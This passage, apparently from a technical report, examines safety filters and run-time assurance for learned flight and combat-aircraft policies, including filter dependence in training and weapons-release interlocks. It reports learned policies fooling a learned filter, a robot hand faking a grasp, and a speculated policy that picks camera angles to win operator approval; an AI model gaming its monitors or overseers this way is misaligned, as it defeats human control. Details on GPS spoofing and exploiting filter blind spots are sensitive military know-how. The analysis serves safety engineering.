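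Barrier functions are harder to use when the safe set comes from a simulation. The filter then needs to know how a small change in the current state would alter the whole simulated path, and for a realistic aircraft this takes a great deal of computing. Guardrails avoids the problem by mixing the two commands:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{des}}+\lambda\,u_b,\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}.$$

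On the edge of the safe set, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup has full control. Well inside the set, $\lambda$ is close to zero. The constant $\beta$ determines how close the aircraft can get to the edge before the backup has much influence. This mixture takes little computation, and in the mathematical model it keeps the aircraft in the safe set, but it does not find the smallest safe correction.

In the X-62A flights, when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down near it as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more influence would have damped the motion, but the designers decided against it because they wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit.

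Some researchers try to make the network itself satisfy the barrier condition. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) tests two such controllers on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft whose planned path led into no-entry zones. Both left the path to avoid the zones, and the newer one needed less computing time.

### The F-16's ground collision system

RTA has been in service on F-16s since the autumn of 2014 as the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which it saved a pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

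The system is a simplex switch with a human pilot as its primary controller. Its recovery maneuver is always a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the maneuver began now, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain plus a buffer. It starts the maneuver when the predicted path touches the buffered terrain, and ends it as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

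To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they concluded that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because the system can't protect pilots who switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it needs has failed. Pilots can also turn it off or select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

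Auto GCAS is good evidence that a simple backup can save an aircraft from a failing primary controller. It is weaker evidence about learned policies, because pilots rarely come close to hitting the ground and the system seldom has to act, whereas a policy that earns reward near a limit may trigger its filter in every fight. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system is 98 per cent reliable. If that meant one failure in every fifty dangerous approaches, the system would still prevent most crashes, but a policy that made a hundred such approaches would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one violation.

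The Guardrails flights come closer to that kind of pressure. In one ten-minute test, the pilot tried several times to cross a boundary, descend below an altitude floor and exceed a g-force limit. The aircraft stayed outside the boundary and above the floor throughout.

The ground also stays still, unlike the aircraft that a related system, Auto ACAS, is designed to avoid. Auto ACAS evaluates nine escape manoeuvres instead of one. With several available, a filter can wait until only one still works and then fly it, which keeps interruptions to a minimum.

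For uncrewed aircraft, the standards body ASTM International has published F3269, its first standard on RTA. It describes a simplex design that can have several backup functions, such as one each for the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. A later version also allows filters that correct commands instead of switching to a backup. Hobbs and colleagues see such standards as a near-term route to certifying controllers too complex to verify directly. Most of the proof then concerns the monitor, the decision logic and the backup. A manufacturer can use the standard to build a filter, but someone still has to supply the limits and show that the model behind them is right.

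### Learning when to switch

Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the switch itself. A network chose at every step between an untrusted controller and a backup, and earned a reward of 1 for each step on which it used the untrusted one. A violation brought a penalty large enough to outweigh everything else:

$$p=-\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}.$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $n$ is the number of states, though in the experiments $n$ is instead the number of steps in a run. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and $n = 400$, the penalty is about 1,490 and the total reward for a run is at most 200, so even a violation at the last step, after discounting, cancels all the reward.

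Miller and colleagues prove that if a safe way of switching exists, the best policy under this penalty never causes a violation. Their model has finitely many states and no randomness, so the policy can be certain of avoiding a violation. The result is therefore consistent with the separation example, in which no finite penalty eliminated violations because random errors always left some risk. The proof covers only the best policy, which training may not find.

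In the aircraft experiment, a simulated follower flew behind a leader that circled among obstacles. Miller and colleagues compared the learned switch with reachability analysis, which computes every state the follower could reach and switches if any is unsafe. In 100 runs with varied conditions, the learned switch used the untrusted controller 89 per cent of the time, while reachability analysis used it 48 per cent of the time. Neither caused a violation, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 3 per cent of runs.

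The learned switch was also faster, taking less than 4 milliseconds per decision compared with about 185 for reachability analysis. A policy that acts 50 times a second leaves 20 milliseconds for each decision, so reachability analysis could not have run fast enough on that computer.

The learned switch's advantage was not consistent. In a two-dimensional task with an obstacle, reachability analysis let the untrusted controller run 78 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the learned switch. In a simpler car-following task, the car came closer than the minimum distance in one of three set-ups with reachability analysis, in two with a less computationally demanding method based on ordinary simulations, and in none with the learned switch.

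These results give little evidence about whether RTA can contain a learned combat policy, because the untrusted controllers were hand-written formulas and the leader flew a fixed path. A learned switch also brings back the problem RTA was meant to solve, since safety now depends on an unverified neural network with more than 600,000 parameters.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by restricting their learned switch for a six-rotor drone to a weighted sum of a few quantities, such as velocity, wind and the direction of the nearest boundary. An engineer can inspect those weights. The switch still consistently outperformed a hand-designed one, which suggests that a filter does not always need a large network to benefit from learning.

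### How a filter can fail

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* examines a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash to find possible failures before the system is built. In the test, a neural network flies a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, while a barrier-function filter enforces a minimum separation and a boundary. A human safety pilot backs up the filter, as do the test aircraft's own safety trips, which disconnect the experimental controller near certain limits.

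The method is to work out what happens if each signal between components is wrong, missing, early, late, or lasts too long. The analysis lists six hazards, including lost separation and leaving the permitted airspace, and fourteen common causes, such as loss of GPS, data dropouts and unexpected manoeuvres.

An RTA filter depends on accurate position and heading data. If the aircraft in the turning example approaches at 35 degrees but its sensors indicate 30, the filter starts 70 metres too late. The formation study requires both aircraft to check that their data are reasonable, and the lead to sample all parts of its position report at the same moment. Such checks will catch a sudden jump of ten kilometres, but probably not a slow drift of 60 metres. If the data become too uncertain, the wingman must follow a contingency plan, and according to the study, writing those plans is a substantial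 task in itself.

Model error can defeat the filter even with perfect sensors. If a heavy load limits the aircraft to 4 g, its turn radius is about 1,645 metres. A filter designed for 5 g intervenes 1,425 metres from the zone, but the aircraft needs 1,770 metres to turn away, so it ends up 345 metres inside. A 25-metre-per-second wind towards the zone has a similar effect, pushing the aircraft about 215 metres during the delay and a 5 g turn. The model in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* does not include wind.

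That model also simplified how the aircraft responds to commands. In tests with a 4 g limit, Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured force exceeded it by fractions of a g. These overshoots were violations under the strict definition of a hard limit, although the flights counted as successes. The designers could have prevented the overshoots by capping commands below 4 g or by modeling the controls more accurately.

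On a direct approach, each tenth of a second of delay brings the aircraft 25 metres closer to the zone. The time needed to roll is easy to overlook. A level 5 g turn needs about 78 degrees of bank, so an aircraft already banked that far towards the zone has to roll through 157 degrees before it can make that turn away. At 180 degrees per second this takes almost 0.9 seconds, so a fixed allowance of half a second would not be enough. For the first half of the roll, the aircraft is still turning towards the zone.

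Keeping the 500-foot separation depends much on the other pilot. The Have Leash plan assumes that the lead flies a planned manoeuvre with limited deviation, that nobody is hostile, and that the safety pilot takes over if an unexpected aircraft comes close. A dogfight breaks all three assumptions, and an opponent who triggers the backup on purpose could wait for the aircraft at the end of its turn. The Guardrails flights did not test separation, and Guardrails' designers list collision avoidance as future work.

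Two limits can also require opposite manoeuvres, as can happen with combined shields. One RTA design, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, gives each limit its own monitor and backup and deals with the most urgent danger first. Hobbs and colleagues note that such a system might send the aircraft across a boundary to avoid the ground. An integrated filter checks each manoeuvre against all the limits and may find one that satisfies them all, but it costs more to develop.

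Sometimes no such manoeuvre exists. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, faced this with a satellite that had to keep its antenna, solar panel and sensors pointed in acceptable directions. They added a slack variable $\delta_i$ to each limit that may give way:

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\;\|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2+\sum_i p_i\delta_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_i+k_ih_i\ge\delta_i.$$

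A negative $\delta_i$ lets the system approach limit $i$ faster than the filter normally allows, and cross it if necessary. The penalty $p_i$ is very large, for example $10^{12}$, so this happens only when the limits cannot all be met. At least one limit has no slack and is never relaxed. Every limit with slack is, strictly, a soft limit. For a fighter, someone would have to decide in advance whether to risk a collision or cross a border, and that should be a commander rather than a programmer.

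A backup manoeuvre can protect its own aircraft but endanger others. For example, a turn away from a zone might cross a wingman's path. The drone in Lazarus and colleagues' study cuts its engines and opens a parachute, which keeps it inside its boundary but leaves it little control over where it lands. The formation study covers cases where the wingman's movements force the lead to change course. In that study, the filter's own manoeuvres must also stay within the aircraft's structural limits and what the pilot can physically tolerate.

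Finally, the filter can fail. In Have Leash, a filter that detects its own fault sends an error signal, and control passes automatically to the safety pilot. An uncrewed combat aircraft has no safety pilot, so it would need a second backup that does not depend on whatever failed.

### Caution and mission performance

Engineers can cover many of these errors with a larger buffer, but the allowances add up. If the filter allows for a 4 g turn, half a second of delay, a 25-metre-per-second wind and a position error of 60 metres, it has to act about 2,100 metres from the edge on a direct approach, instead of 1,425. The policy can still fly parallel to the edge inside that strip, but it cannot point straight at an opponent there, so an opponent who knows about the filter could use the strip as a refuge.

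The switch designed by Lazarus and colleagues loses 1 point if the drone leaves its permitted area and $\alpha$ points if the switch opens the parachute, which ends the mission. Suppose there is one last chance to act, and the drone will leave the area with probability $q$ unless the parachute opens. Opening it is worthwhile only if $q$ is greater than $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the switch accepts a risk of up to 10 per cent to save the mission. This setting may suit a delivery drone over empty fields, but it would make a national border a soft limit, because the switch would risk a crossing to continue the mission.

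Better information can make the filter less restrictive without adding risk. If the filter has the aircraft's current weight and speed, it doesn't have to assume a 4 g turn when 5 g is available. A reliable wind estimate removes most of the wind allowance when the wind blows away from the zone. Designers can also improve the backup, which Guardrails suggests because its filter began to act quite far from the altitude floor. They can also train the policy with the filter switched on so that it learns to avoid interventions, although Hamilton and colleagues warn that it may come to depend on the filter instead.

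## Training with a safety filter switched on

A safety filter can run during training as well as in flight. It then prevents violations while the policy is still learning, but the learning algorithm gets no data on what the uncorrected actions would have led to. The policy may learn to stay inside the limit, or it may learn to fly in a way that works only while the filter keeps correcting it.

### How silent corrections affect learning

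In the turning example, when an aircraft is 1,800 metres from the no-entry zone and flying straight at it, the barrier-function filter makes it turn at 5.5 degrees per second or more. If the policy commands no turn, or a turn of 4 degrees per second, the filter changes the command to 5.5. The aircraft flies the same path in both cases, and the policy earns the same reward. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the rewards of different actions, so the policy can't learn from these rewards to prefer one command over the other.

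Careless commands can even increase a policy's reward. If the reward is higher for finishing early, a good strategy may be to command full speed throughout and let the filter brake at the last safe moment.

Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to record a blocked action in the training data. One is to give it a penalty. The other is to give it the reward that its safe replacement earned. They note that under the second method the policy never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, and that these actions may well become part of its best strategy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording the replacement instead of the blocked action when training the critic, the part of the algorithm that predicts future reward. Otherwise the critic learns to associate outcomes with actions that were never carried out.

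That objection matters mainly if the policy will eventually fly without the filter. If the filter stays on permanently, it makes a safe turn when the policy commands no turn, so the critic's prediction is correct for the policy and filter together.

### Tests with the filter on and off

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, partly to find out whether policies would become dependent on a safety filter. In the simplest task, the policy had to keep a pendulum within one radian (57 degrees) of upright. The other two were docking tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three. A spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and had to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20.

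The study used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. For the docking task, the filter was either a simplex switch or a barrier-function filter. Each type had an explicit version, which used a formula for the safe set, and an implicit version, which simulated the backup controller. The pendulum task used only an implicit simplex switch. For every combination, the researchers trained ten policies with different random seeds, then ran each policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

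The table shows docking results for PPO and the implicit simplex switch. Success is the share of runs that ended in a proper docking.

| Task | Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Steps over the limit per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | No filter, no penalty | 0.73 | 0.27 | 144 |
| 2D | Penalty for violations | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| 2D | Filter | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 |
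| 2D | Filter and penalty for interventions | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
| 3D | No filter, no penalty | 0.35 | 0.27 | 149 |
| 3D | Penalty for violations | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| 3D | Filter | 0.50 | 0.44 | 152 |
| 3D | Filter and penalty for interventions | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.2 |

Hamilton and colleagues call a policy dependent if its performance drops significantly when they remove the filter. In 2D docking, success fell from 0.92 to 0.34, and a penalty for each intervention reduced the drop without preventing it. In 3D docking, the penalised policies did just as well without the filter. Dependence also varied with the random seed, so the 0.34 average includes some policies that managed without the filter. They conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence, and that an intervention penalty makes it less likely.

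The policies in the first row of the table had never trained with a filter, yet their success also fell, from 0.73 to 0.27, when the filter was off. A drop therefore doesn't prove that a policy learned to rely on the filter. Without the filter, the filter-trained policies did slightly better than policies that had no safety training. They seem to have learned almost nothing about the speed limit from training with the filter in this task, which is a milder problem than learning bad habits.

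Success is also a poor measure of whether a policy keeps to a limit, because a spacecraft can speed for most of the approach and still dock. In 2D docking, policies trained with the explicit simplex switch and no penalty succeeded about as often with the filter off (0.83) as with it on (0.85), but with it off they exceeded the speed limit for about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Even the best policies in the table averaged about one step over the limit per run, so none reliably kept to a hard limit on its own.

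The intervention penalty may have failed in 2D docking because it was too small. It was 0.001 per step, while docking earned a reward of 1 and the plain penalty for speeding was at least 0.1 per step. The penalised 2D policies triggered the filter about 108 times per run, which reduced their reward by only 0.11. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work.

Policies trained on the pendulum barely came to depend on the filter, probably because the reward was highest when the pendulum stood upright, far from its limit. PPO policies rarely needed the filter except when the researchers recorded its corrected action as the policy's own. With the filter off, the average score of those policies fell from 851 to 307 out of about 1,000, and the pendulum went past its limit after about 65 of 200 steps. The same method almost never produced a successful docking with PPO.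 A likely reason is that PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by the current policy, and the filter had chosen the corrected ones.

Across all the experiments, training with a plain penalty for violations and no filter gave the most consistently good policies. The study judged policies by their performance with the filter off, which suits those trained without one. Its comparison of algorithms is less informative, because SAC policies rarely docked at all and the rewards had been chosen for PPO. Hamilton and colleagues saw policies depend on the filter more often with PPO, which is on-policy (it learns from the current policy's own actions), than with SAC, which is off-policy and can also learn from other data. But Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that the learning algorithm's exact objective, rather than this distinction,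 predicts whether a policy adapts to overrides or ignores them.

### When the filter stays on

Filters look much better in studies that never remove them. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. Shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

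Learning was faster in the grid worlds partly because the policy could submit a ranked list of three actions. When the shield rejected some of them, the algorithm could update its estimates for several actions in a single step. In Seaquest, the shield enforced its rules but made no difference to learning.

These results don't contradict the docking experiments, because Alshiekh and colleagues measured how well the learner and shield performed together, not whether the learner needed the shield.

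*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce final performance if it is on in both training and use. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every action that would leave the safe set and changes no others. This filter never changes the actions of a policy that is safe by itself, so the best safe policy performs equally well with the filter on. Every filtered policy is also safe, so none can score higher. The proof does not restrict what the policy commands when the filter will override it, so it guarantees nothing about how the policy behaves without the filter.

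In experiments with a simulated car and five seeds per method, a filter that simulated its backup manoeuvre allowed no violations during training. A second filter, which used a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two standard methods. Rewards with each filter were at least as high as with the standard methods.

A robot game is closer to air combat because it includes an opponent. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four-legged robots try to reach a touchdown line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. They first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to force violations, then trained the playing policy with the filter on. In the symmetric version of the game, the playing policy won 76.5 per cent of its games against a pool of other policies.

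Wu and colleagues also added the filter to policies that had been trained without it. In the symmetric game, this raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22 percentage points and changed win rates by no more than about 7 points. In a version with an attacker and a defender, one policy's win rate fell from 68 to 46 per cent and its safety did not improve. They explain that such policies keep outputting unsafe actions, so the filter keeps interrupting them. A policy trained with the filter learns tactics that need fewer interruptions, and feints and abrupt turns appeared earlier in its training.

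*FAITH* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the reward has no safety term and the policy adapts to the filter only through the filter's effect on the task.

The robot results are still weak for a hard limit. Even with its filter on, the best policy completed only 90 per cent of symmetric games without a violation, because the filter was itself a learned approximation. Against a human opponent, it avoided violations in 17 of 20 rounds. Wu and colleagues also prove that a perfect filter leaves a policy with no exploitable weakness, but only if both players commit to safe actions, which an enemy pilot does not do.

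### Penalising interventions

An intervention penalty gives the policy a reason to propose safe commands itself. It works better if it depends on the size of the error. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, add this term to the reward:

$$\min\{\dot h(x,u_{\text{des}})+k\,h(x),\,0\}\;+\;e^{-\|u_{\text{des}}-u\|^2/\sigma^2}-1.$$

As before, $h$ is positive inside the safe set, $u_{\text{des}}$ is the policy's command and $u$ is the command after filtering. The first part measures how badly the policy's command breaks the filter's condition. For the aircraft 1,800 metres from the zone, with $k=0.25$, this part is −125 if the policy commands no turn and about −34 if it commands a turn of 4 degrees per second. A flat penalty would be the same for both commands, although the turn is much closer to being safe. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the second part grows with the size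 of the correction.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no added term | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Added term only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and added term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Here the filter-only policy did worse without the filter than a policy that had never trained with one. The result probably differs from the docking results because the ordinary reward already included a collision penalty. The unfiltered policy hit obstacles during training and learned from the penalty, but the filter-only policy couldn't because the filter prevented those collisions.

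The added term accounts for most of the improvement with the filter off. Including the filter in training as well raised success only from 91.9 to 92.7 per cent, which could easily be chance in 1,000 trials. With random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap was larger, at 91.7 against 87.6 per cent. Yang and colleagues also use such policies without a filter on a humanoid robot that climbs stairs. A failure rate of 7 per cent might be tolerable in a research robot, but it is too high for an aircraft flying near a border without a filter.

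Intervention penalties have drawbacks too. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only a shielded learner without penalties found the shortest route. A penalty also rewards a policy for not triggering the filter, which is not always the same as avoiding danger. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which a policy learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter. If a flight filter has a blind spot, for example because its radar track lags in a hard turn, training with an intervention penalty could lead the policy into it.

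### What dependence means for the design

A policy that depends on the filter is as safe as an independent one as long as the filter is on and working. But dependence removes much of the benefit of having two layers of protection, and if the filter stops working altogether, nothing else keeps the aircraft within the limit. In the separation example, the policy and an imperfect filter together allowed about 26 violations per million passes. If a dependent policy would violate the limit on half its passes, the same filter, which misses one dangerous command in a hundred, would allow 5,000 violations per million.

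Dependence on the filter also makes it harder to change, because a policy that has adapted to one filter may fly badly with another. If engineers widen the margin around a border or install a new backup manoeuvre, they should test the policy again and possibly retrain it.

For an uncrewed fighter, the sensible choice is to train with penalties for both violations and filter interventions, keep the filter on in flight, and test the policy without it in simulation, where a violation harms nobody. This test should use the exact network that will fly, because results vary so much between seeds.

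Engineers should also log every intervention, in training and in flight. With a good filter, a careful policy and a reckless one can both record zero violations, and the intervention count helps distinguish them. It also shows how often safety depended on the filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a study of a drifting car, the filter made heavy corrections early in training and fewer as the policy improved. If corrections do not decline during training, the policy may be relying on them. A sudden rise in interventions during service could mean that an opponent has found a way to trigger the filter.

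The number of times a filter is triggered means little without a description of the filter. In 2D docking, policies trained with plain penalties triggered the explicit simplex switch about once per run, while policies trained the same way triggered the explicit barrier-function filter 135 times, because that filter makes small corrections well before the limit. The size and duration of each correction therefore belong in the log as well.

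The log should also include a measurement of violations that is independent of the filter. In 3D docking with the implicit simplex switch, Hamilton and colleagues recorded only one intervention in 1,000 runs for the policies with an intervention penalty. With the filter off, the same policies exceeded the speed limit for an average of 1.2 steps per run, so the filter must have let small violations pass.

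## Which limits on weapons use a machine can check

Limits on firing tend to be easier to enforce than limits on where an aircraft flies, but harder to check. An aircraft close to a border may no longer have room to turn, whereas holding fire satisfies every limit on a weapon's use until the weapon leaves the aircraft. A filter therefore needs no backup manoeuvre and only has to block the release signal whenever a shot would break a limit. How hard it is to tell whether a shot would break one depends on what information the check needs.

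| Information needed | Example of a limit | What a filter can enforce | What the designer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own position and time | Fire only in this area, for the next 40 minutes | No release outside the stored boundary or after the deadline | The navigation data and the stored boundary |
| Another aircraft's position | No shots at aircraft beyond the border | No release at a radar track near or beyond the border | The accuracy of the track and the target's next move |
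| An object's class | Fire only at enemy bombers | No release unless a classifier's score is high enough | The classifier's error rate on that day's traffic |
| A person's consent | No shot without an operator's approval | No release without a valid signal | The operator's information and attention |
| A legal judgement | No attack with excessive civilian harm | Substitutes only, such as a ban on firing over towns | That the substitute fits the case |

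### Position, time and jamming

Time limits are the easiest to check. A clock that drifts by one part in a million is off by less than three milliseconds after 40 minutes. The designer still has to decide what the deadline applies to. If a missile takes 30 seconds to reach its target and the engagement must be over by the deadline, the filter has to block releases during the 30 seconds before it.

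Position is less certain because an enemy can interfere with its measurement. Military aircraft usually combine satellite navigation with inertial navigation, which adds up the aircraft's measured accelerations and rotations. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal and leaves only the inertial system, whose error typically grows by about one nautical mile per hour, or 100 feet per minute. A geographic filter can still enforce the limit by widening its margin at that rate or somewhat faster, but this leaves the aircraft less room to fight. After 40 minutes the extra margin is 4,000 feet, as much as the fighter in the no-entry example needs for its turn.

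Spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals, is more dangerous because the receiver computes a wrong position without any sign of a fault. A comparison with the inertial system can miss an error that grows at 1.5 feet per second, because it looks like ordinary inertial drift. After 20 minutes, the aircraft could be 1,800 feet inside a no-entry zone while a working filter records no violation. Matching radar or camera images to a stored map would give an independent check.

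Checking a limit on the target's position also involves radar error. If the radar measures direction to within half a degree, it can misplace an aircraft 20 nautical miles away by about 1,060 feet sideways. The target also moves after the shot. At 800 feet per second it covers 24,000 feet during a 30-second missile flight, so it can be on the permitted side of a border at release and across it on impact. A filter could require a buffer of 25,000 feet, or the missile could carry a radio link that lets the aircraft abort the attack.

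### The class of an object

A classifier is software that sorts the objects sensors detect into classes. Suppose the sensors detect 1,000 objects, of which 20 are valid targets. The classifier accepts 95 per cent of the valid targets and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the rest. That makes $0.95\times20=19$ valid targets and $0.01\times980=9.8$ other objects. About 10 of the 29 accepted objects (34 per cent) are not valid targets, even though the classifier sorts 99 per cent of all objects correctly.

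The errors dominate because there are so many more objects that are not targets. With the same classifier and a different mix, the result changes completely:

| Valid targets per 1,000 contacts | Accepted | Wrongly accepted | Share of accepted that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 84% |
| 20 | 28.8 | 9.8 | 34% |
| 200 | 198 | 8.0 | 4% |

A filter can enforce "no release below this score" without exception, but it can enforce the limit the commander cares about, "no release at anything except a valid target", only with some probability. The classifier's test results are not enough to calculate that probability, because it also depends on the traffic in the area.

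To bring the wrong share down to 1 per cent with 20 valid targets, the classifier could wrongly accept only about one in 5,000 of the other objects. Adding a second sensor might be easier. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, requiring both to agree would cut the wrong share to about 0.5 per cent but miss one more valid target. But objects that look like targets on radar may look like targets in infrared too, and an enemy who builds decoys will try to make them match on both. If the second sensor also accepted half of the objects that the first wrongly accepted, the share would still be 21 per cent.

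*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers a congressional watchdog's survey of military AI projects. Officials acknowledged that some projects did not closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. The survey included target-recognition projects, which may or may not have been among those that fell short.

A limit can also name particular objects instead of a class. Under DoD Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense says that a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as such a group, but a type of aircraft does not.

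This kind of limit is easier to check while the sensors track the target continuously. A filter can require an unbroken radar track from selection to release, and cancel the selection if the track breaks. Without that requirement, it can be unclear what the limit allows. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. Aircraft scatter much faster than tanks, and a fighter that drops off radar for one minute at 800 feet per second can reappear anywhere within eight nautical miles.

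### Consent and the firing interlock

A firing interlock is a device outside the policy that makes release impossible without a signal the policy cannot produce. In a crewed fighter, the pilot's master arm switch does this. For an uncrewed aircraft, one could work as follows:

1. The policy requests permission to fire at a numbered radar track.
2. The operator examines the track and approves or refuses.
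3. On approval, the operator's console sends a message containing the track number and an expiry time, signed with a secret cryptographic key that the policy's computer does not hold.
4. A separate circuit on the aircraft checks the signature, the number and the time. If all are correct, it enables one shot at that track.

The expiry time and the one-shot rule prevent anyone from reusing a recorded approval. If the radio link fails, no message arrives and the weapon stays locked. As with a shield, the guarantee does not depend on how the network was trained. The interlock also needs no model of how aircraft fly. If the key stays secret and the policy has no other path to the release circuit, "no release without a signal" is as hard a limit as engineering can offer.

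The commander, though, wants weapons to hit only what a person has decided to hit, and that limit can fail while the interlock works perfectly. The operator may approve an airliner's track because the display labels it a bomber. In the classifier example, an operator who sees only the label has no basis for rejecting any of the ten wrong contacts. If an operator with a camera image catches 80 per cent of them and approves every valid target, two of the 21 approved contacts are still wrong.

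The approval can also be applied to the wrong object. When two aircraft cross, radar software may swap their track numbers, so a signed approval for one enables a shot at the other. After release, a missile that finds its own target may lock on to something near the approved target instead. Under the directive, some such missiles count as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the seeker's view, so even the directive's definition of operator control depends partly on probability.

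Bad information can invalidate an operator's consent before any aircraft takes off. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that early in the war in Iran, the US mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. A filter that compared the aim point with the approved target list would have allowed the strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads up to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. That chain matters for consent because it determines what the operator sees.

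A learned policy's flight path determines the angle from which the operator's camera shows the target. If training rewarded approved shots, the policy might learn to favour angles that win approval over angles that reveal what the object is. This is speculation, but a robot hand has similarly learned to look as if it were grasping an object. Designers can avoid the incentive by not rewarding approval itself.

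### Consent in current uncrewed fighters

Collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force intends to fly alongside crewed fighters. For the YFQ-44A, one of these jets, the Air Force leaves the decision to fire missiles to a human operator. Similarly, in the 2025 Gripen trials, the software only prompted the pilot to fire, and the pilot controlled the trigger.

Operators may soon have to give consent under more pressure. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, reported that a CCA had flown with crewed fighters, and Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, reported that CCAs would join the Emerald Flag exercise. If one pilot handled requests from four uncrewed jets, each sending one every 20 seconds, the pilot would have five seconds per decision while also flying a fighter. The interlock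 accepts the pilot's consent whether the pilot studied the target or pressed the button by reflex.

It also matters whether a circuit or only a procedure enforces the operator's decision. Anduril, which builds the YFQ-44A, also makes the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final call on each target. If such a rule exists only in software settings or standing orders, an update or a new order can remove it. *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force chose the software company Shield AI in February 2026 to supply autonomy for CCAs. Updates to the policy would not change an interlock outside the supplier's software.

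American policy does not require human consent for every shot. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and sets out how to get one approved. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase without an agreed definition. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but Horowitz (2025), the former Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, calls the supposed requirement for a human in the loop a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. NOTUS reports that the Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill would write similar words about human judgement into law without explaining what that judgement involves.

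### The American rule on time and area

The directive's most concrete rule ties engagements to an intended timeframe and area. Testing, training and procedures must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will keep to these limits and other relevant constraints. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive contained the time limit but no geographic one. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, noted that the 2023 version added a geographic limit but also loosened the standard. The earlier text required measures that would "ensure" compliance, while the newer text uses the softer standard of "sufficient confidence". In the terms used for penalties and budgets, this change turned a state-wise limit into a probabilistic one without specifying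 the probability. The directive leaves it to a senior Pentagon official to develop minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

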